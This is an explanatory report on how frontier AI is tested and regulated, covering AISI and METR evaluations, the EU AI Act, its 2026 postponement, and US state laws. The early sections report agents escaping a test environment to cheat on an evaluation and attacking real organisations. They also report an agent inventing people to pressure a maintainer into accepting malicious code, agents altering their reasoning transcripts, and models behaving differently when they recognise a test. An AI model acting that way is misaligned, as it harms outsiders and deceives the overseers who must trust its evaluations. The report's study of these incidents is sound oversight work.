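In late July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Seven models attempted a challenge on simulated networks across 122 runs. To measure the models' full ability, the testers had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, which the agents needed to download tools. Both choices were common practice.

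AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on someone's vigilance.

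The agents were trying to solve their assigned task, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. A mistake in the instructions led some of them to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The mistake cannot fully explain their behavior, because agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. The testers had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they assumed that models with safety training did not need that instruction.

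The counts don't give a reliable failure rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, and the rest came from nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%. But most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the messages and accounts it left online. The runs were therefore not independent, although the usual statistics assume they are. The configuration was also unlike anything the public can buy.

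AISI noticed the problem only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped the runs within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. It has since begun building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and now requires testers to justify internet access each time. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling for a broader conversation about how to test agents safely.

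OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Claude models attacked three companies during Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. METR is investigating those incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period in question and permits Anthropic's staff to tell it confidential information.

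A test of dangerous abilities can therefore endanger people who never agreed to take part, which a bias audit of a hiring program cannot easily do. Cutting off internet access would remove much of that danger, but it would also make the test less like a real attack, and an agent that behaves well offline might not do so online.

### When a model recognises a test

AISI could not say when the agent in its most serious case understood that its actions were real. In a follow-up reported on 23 October, AISI replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful, so its answers about what was right were a poor guide to what it would do.

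Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output more often described it as a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

The results alone cannot settle the dispute. Suppose model A never recognises a test and attacks in 2% of runs. Model B recognises 90% of tests. It never attacks in a situation it classifies as a test, but attacks in 20% of all others. B therefore attacks in 20% of the 10% of tests it misses, which is 2% of all test runs, the same rate as A. In real use, A would still attack in 2% of cases, but B would attack in up to 20%.

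Counting only the runs in which a model does not mention a test may not solve the problem, because a model may notice a test without saying so. Records of real use avoid the problem, as they do for hiring software, but they become available too late for a decision about release. They also leave out a stage specific to frontier developers, who use their strongest models internally first. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought the published evaluations might not represent how the models had been used.

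For that reason METR (2026) prefers to assess a whole company periodically instead of checking one model at release. It tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside the four companies during one month, whether or not a release was due.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

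The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, whose rules legislators have postponed. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

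The Act does not require outsiders to do the testing. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, independent external evaluators must test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that the company can show is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been assessed, so a modest update may not need a new external evaluation. The second applies if the company searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. The company must then allow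 for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The second exception is understandable, but it makes the requirement weakest when evaluators are scarce. A company can also affect whether qualified evaluators come forward, because it can influence how attractive its offer is.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can also fine providers and order them to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, had roughly 125 staff in 2025, who also handled research, innovation policy and the rest of the Act.

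The Commission's first prominent use of these powers has been to question OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked them how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. In their letter, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify these, for example on computing power and test results. Self-assessment of high-risk systems has drawn a similar objection, but here the Commission deals with only a handful of companies,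 so it could conceivably check each one properly.

### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to pass her changes in 2026.

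| | EU rules for general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Independent audit | Not required by the Act; the Code of Practice calls for outside tests, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | To the AI Office, without undue delay | To the state, normally within 15 days | To the state, within 72 hours |
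| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 requires a developer to explain its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with a new model. A developer can meet the second requirement by reporting that they were only slightly involved. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

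SB 53 lets the state's attorney general enforce a company's voluntary policy. A company that promises to test every model for a certain danger and then skips a test breaks the law. Skipping that test may be legal if the company never promised to run it, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the policy vague. Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it has kept its promises.

A federal law could displace both state laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In autumn 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, liked some of its provisions but did not think it clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could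 have handled the matter better. He also said that it had supported SB 53 and had wanted that law to be stronger. The bill was still a draft in late October. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, so the terms of any override are now harder to predict.

### Levels of assurance and licensed verifiers

None of these laws specifies how thorough an outside review must be. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and co-authors described earlier, suggests labelling audits with one of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems in which the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. At higher levels, the auditor examines more of the organisation over a longer period and verifies more information independently. The highest, AAL-4, is a continuous audit designed to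 work even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal would make AAL-1 the starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 the near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

Readers could use the label to judge how much to trust a favorable finding. METR's October review, which rested on one document, would get the lowest level, if it qualified for any. METR's embedded team could support a higher level, though working inside the company is not enough to catch deliberate concealment. The levels don't set the standard a company has to meet, so an auditor could rigorously verify that a company met a standard that was too low.

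Other proposals would have the state license private verifiers and set the outcomes they must achieve, such as an acceptably low risk of a model helping someone build a weapon. The verifiers would devise the tests, and developers would choose which verifier to use. The non-profit Fathom promotes a version of this in which the verifiers are called "independent verification organizations". California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate such bodies, and an early version gave certified developers a defense against some lawsuits.

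Supporters expect private verifiers to hire experts and revise tests faster than a government agency could. But the design recreates the incentive problem of the EU's notified bodies. If a certificate protects a company in court, it is worth a lot of money, and the company will look for the verifier most likely to grant it. Regulators could revoke the licenses of lenient verifiers, but only if they had enough expertise to recognise leniency. A shortage of that expertise was one reason for using private verifiers. The two ideas could be combined by licensing verifiers and assigning a level to each audit.

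In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for either. She argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She concludes that outsiders should investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy what works, independent scientists could dispute the findings, and everyone could see which evaluators are good.

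This account of the state of the science is persuasive, but some claims are precise enough for an auditor to check today, such as whether a company ran a promised test or reported an incident in time.

### Six people inside Anthropic

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR accepts no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million through a RAND program paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, though he cannot show that anyone intended the money for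 METR.

Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's free model use and revocable access are hard to reconcile with the second condition. But METR has twice in 2026 published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which is more than most auditors hired under the Digital Services Act did when they assessed systemic risks. That is a reason to trust METR's reports, but METR has no power to make Anthropic act on them.

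Frontier developers have a stronger case for confidentiality than makers of hiring software did. Details of a dangerous ability could help criminals, and details of training could help competitors go faster, which might also increase the risk. But the company decides what is sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions under the new arrangement. METR can disclose that something was redacted and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, but readers still can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions. METR's heavily redacted November assessment could not meet Cotra's test, which is that outsiders should be able to read a report and form their own view.

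Gyges estimates that METR has about 35 staff, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six people cannot watch all of Anthropic's employees, but bank supervisors do not watch every bank employee either. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

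Slow reviews are a problem even with enough staff. METR's verdicts on Anthropic's July models appeared on 20 October and 5 November, 14 and 16 weeks after the date the company's report covered. METR had meanwhile evaluated Mythos 5.1. Making developers wait for a full review of every version would fix this but delay each release by months, and a company that waited alone would fall behind its rivals. A quick check at release, plus a thorough review of the company a few times a year, takes less time but lets some models out before anyone independent has looked at them closely.

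Evaluators increasingly use AI to read agents' records because there are too many for people to review. According to GovAI's Sam Manning, the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on those records "super, super unreliable".

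## 2024 to 2026: the EU prepares its conformity assessments and postpones them

The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months. Legislators gave two main reasons in the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union: the technical standards were late, and many member states had not set up the authorities that appoint assessors and supervise companies.

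### More than three years for one standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, seven months before legislators agreed on the Act, so the drafters started from a text that was still changing. The drafters missed the first deadline, April 2025. That June, the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

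The drafters could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, unchanged. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose its controls, whereas Article 17 of the Act lists what every provider's quality management system must contain.

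CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. A draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, and the final version came out in July 2026. The standard gave companies no legal advantage until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Since then, a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet Article 17.

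CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Article 17 requires such a system to include procedures for controlling design, testing before and after release, managing data, monitoring products in use, reporting serious incidents and keeping records, and to make particular staff accountable. The provider of the CV-ranking program would need a written procedure for testing each new version and somebody responsible for acting on a bad result. ANEC, a consumer organisation that contributed to the drafting, welcomed the standard as a way to turn legal requirements into verifiable processes (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)).

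The presumption does not cover the program itself. A provider can have an excellent procedure for bias tests and still not know whether the Act allows a program to select women at 0.78 times the rate for men. Guidance on such questions would have to come from the missing standards, all of which were still in development as of October 2026. According to Longterm Wiki, their subjects include risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

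EN 18286 took almost a year to get from public comment to citation. At that pace, any draft that has not reached public comment by the end of 2026 will miss the new starting date for listed uses, December 2027. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready.

The gap affects face recognition most. Jacobs and colleagues note that its providers cannot assess their own systems when standards and common specifications are missing, so for now they would have to use a notified body.

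### Assessors without an appointment

Before a certifier can become a notified body for AI, a member state has to create a notifying authority. The certifier then applies to that authority, usually with an accreditation certificate as proof of competence. If the authority is satisfied, it designates the certifier and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have a short period to object.

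Member states should have named their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Some had not announced a choice, and others had not written it into law. On 29 July 2026, almost a year late, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, received its powers to supervise the market and handle complaints under the Act.

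Some certifiers went ahead with accreditation. DEKRA, a German testing company, describes itself as the first to be accredited for biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch accreditation council accredited DEKRA and, according to BSI (2026), gave BSI a temporary accreditation in March 2026. A member state must also designate each firm before it can issue certificates under the Act.

BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German medical technology industry, counts 51 notified bodies in the established system for medical devices, almost all of them authorised to assess medical software. They cannot automatically take on assessments under the AI Act. BSI, one of these bodies, points out that authorities examined whether the bodies' staff understood medical devices but not whether they understood AI-specific risks, because the AI Act did not yet exist.

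These bodies had warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors would delay new products (RAPS). After legislators agreed on the postponement, the bodies' association, Team-NB, complained that it was too short. Medical products gained one year, but almost two years had passed "largely unused" without procedures in member states for designating AI assessors.

The amendment is meant to speed this up. A certifier seeking designation under both medical device law and the AI Act can submit one application and go through one assessment. Applications now use a common list of codes for the kinds of AI a certifier is competent to check. To assess the stadium software described earlier, which identifies people on CCTV, a certifier would need the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. A company whose software detects emotions in recorded speech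 would need a certifier with different codes. Another code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents.

As a stopgap, existing notified bodies for regulated products may assess AI in those products without a separate designation if authorities have already checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. In an explanatory recital, legislators describe this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. The binding article only sets a deadline for applying, so existing bodies could perhaps continue while they wait for a decision. BSI complains that the text does not make clear what they may do in the meantime.

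### What the amendment changed

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The two institutions signed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, three days after publication.

| | Original date | New date |
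|---|---|---|
| Rules for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox available to each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The delay has a lasting effect on older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Legislators have clarified that one unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company that first sells its CV-ranking program in November 2027 could therefore go on selling the same version to new employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Software providers change their products often, so many would soon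 lose the exemption, but it gives them a reason to avoid major changes, including some that might make a program fairer.

The amendment also narrows which AI in products counts as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, performance or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. If a product needs outside assessment only because it might cause radio interference, that no longer makes its AI high-risk. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that companies can skip the matching AI requirement.

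The AI Act's procedures now apply directly to eleven product laws instead of twelve, because machinery was removed from the list. The Commission's replacement rules for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, a manufacturer of the industrial saw described earlier can use the AI Act's standards to show that the saw's hand-detecting camera complies.

For some systems, the Commission will now choose the assessor. The AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT falls into both groups. If such a system is high-risk and needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the assignment immediately for poor work. The provider still pays but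 can no longer look for a lenient assessor. This arrangement excludes AI in regulated products, among other exceptions.

Providers must still register systems they consider exempt, although the Commission originally proposed ending this duty. In the public entry, they name the exemption they rely on but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. A job applicant who looks up a program in the register will see which exemption its provider claims but have little basis for disputing it.

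Another change could make bias audits easier. Companies often do not know the ethnicity of the people their systems assess, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process it when strictly necessary to detect bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, such as an employer that uses a CV-ranking program, and to providers of other AI systems. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. The ban on access protects applicants, but it appears to prevent an employer from giving the records to an outside auditor, who would have to rely on the employer's calculations.

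### Was the delay justified?

The case for delay is strongest where a company needs a notified body. Without one, a medical device maker could not legally sell a safe, fully documented product once the rules applied. BVMed had asked for at least 24 more months for this reason. A company that designs its own tests because a standard is missing may also have to pay to redo them when the standard appears. Parliament presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

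These arguments are weaker for the CV-ranking program. Its provider assesses the program itself, as providers do in seven of the eight listed areas, so the shortage of notified bodies did not prevent the assessment. The provider also doesn't need a harmonised standard to examine its data, test for bias and write instructions for employers. Legislators could have started the self-assessments on time and postponed the rules on biometrics and products. Authorities could then have spent the first year inspecting files and giving advice, which would also have shown them where the standards needed to be clearer. Instead, people turned down for jobs, loans or benefits by high-risk systems have to wait until at least December 2027 for the Act's protection, though laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

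If the rules had started on time, self-assessment without standards or working authorities might have produced files of very uneven quality that nobody read. Germany had no authority with the power to supervise the market until four days before the original starting date. Smaller companies would have had the most trouble, because they cannot easily pay lawyers to interpret a phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy.

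The postponement also has critics who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the burden on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. The amendment does provide some relief, for example by letting somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, use the simplified documentation form that the 2024 Act reserved for small and medium-sized ones. But it leaves almost all the main requirements in place, so companies will face much the same work in December 2027 unless the standards make it easier.

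### Spain's trial run

Spain began testing the assessments in a regulatory sandbox before the rules applied. In such a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time, under an authority's supervision and according to an agreed plan. Spain created its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. In April 2025, the government selected twelve high-risk systems for it, from areas such as employment, biometrics, essential services and medical diagnosis.

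The decree requires participants to apply the main high-risk requirements to their systems and then assess their own compliance. They must document how they manage risks and data, how people oversee the system, how accurate and secure it is, and how they will monitor it after sale. No harmonised standards were available, so participants and officials had to work out what a complete file should contain.

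The most useful product so far is a set of 16 guides that the Spanish AI supervisory agency published in December 2025. They cover the individual requirements and include checklists. The guides are not binding, and following them gives no presumption of conformity, but providers elsewhere in the EU can use them while they wait for the standards. The participants had volunteered, like the companies in Singapore's pilot, so their experience may make compliance look easier than it will be for a company that has never documented its data.

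The 2026 amendment gives other countries until August 2027 to open a sandbox, alone or jointly, and allows the AI Office to run one for the systems it supervises. It also lets providers of AI in most regulated products test their systems under real conditions outside a sandbox before sale, subject to safeguards. Previously, only providers of AI for listed uses could do this.

### Testing models against the Act, and using models to judge files

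Researchers have tried to supply some of the missing measurements. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act's broad principles into technical requirements for language models and matched them with existing benchmarks. For example, they turned fairness into tests of whether a model's answers contain stereotypes or change with a person's ethnicity. They tested 12 well-known models and found shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found the benchmarks weak in some of these areas.

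COMPL-AI shows that engineers can measure some of what the Act requires, but a good score does not establish compliance. The Act sets no minimum score, and the researchers chose the benchmarks based on their interpretation of the Act. The tests also examine a general-purpose model, while a conformity assessment covers a finished system. The provider of the CV-ranking program would still have to test how the program ranks applicants, even if the underlying model had a high fairness score.

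Much of a conformity assessment consists of reading documents, and assessors have started to use AI in their work. Experts at an industry conference in Barcelona discussed how notified bodies and makers of healthcare products use it, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) built *AIReg-Bench* to test how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act. They had a language model write 120 excerpts from technical documentation for fictional but plausible AI systems, some of which broke the rules. Legal experts judged whether and how each system violated particular articles of the Act. The researchers then gave the same excerpts to other language models and compared their verdicts with the experts'.

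The best models came close to the experts' judgements, and newer models would probably do better. An assessor could reasonably use one to find gaps in a long file or to decide which files to read first. But real files are longer and messier than these excerpts, and companies that want to pass will write them more carefully. A model that reads only the file also cannot verify the file's claims. If a provider writes that recruiters can overrule its program, somebody has to check whether they can and whether they ever do.

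### What an assessment may cost

The best-known cost estimates come from the Commission's preparations for the 2021 proposal, so they predate both the final Act and its standards. The Commission assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000 to develop. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000 and that verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to between 5% and 9% of the development cost. A deployer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the use requires it.

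These figures leave out what is the largest cost for some companies. In a study for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A start-up whose only product is a €170,000 CV-ranking program could spend more on the management system than on the program. A company with ten such products would spend €19,300 to €33,000 per product on setup, and one that already has a quality system would only need to extend it.

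Cost estimates per system can thus differ by a factor of ten or more without contradicting each other, depending on how many systems a company sells and what it already does. High fixed costs hurt small companies most, so the amendment lets more of them meet parts of the quality-management requirement in a simplified way. The Commission has yet to write the guidelines that define those parts. Until those guidelines and the remaining standards exist, nobody can estimate with much confidence what a typical provider will pay.
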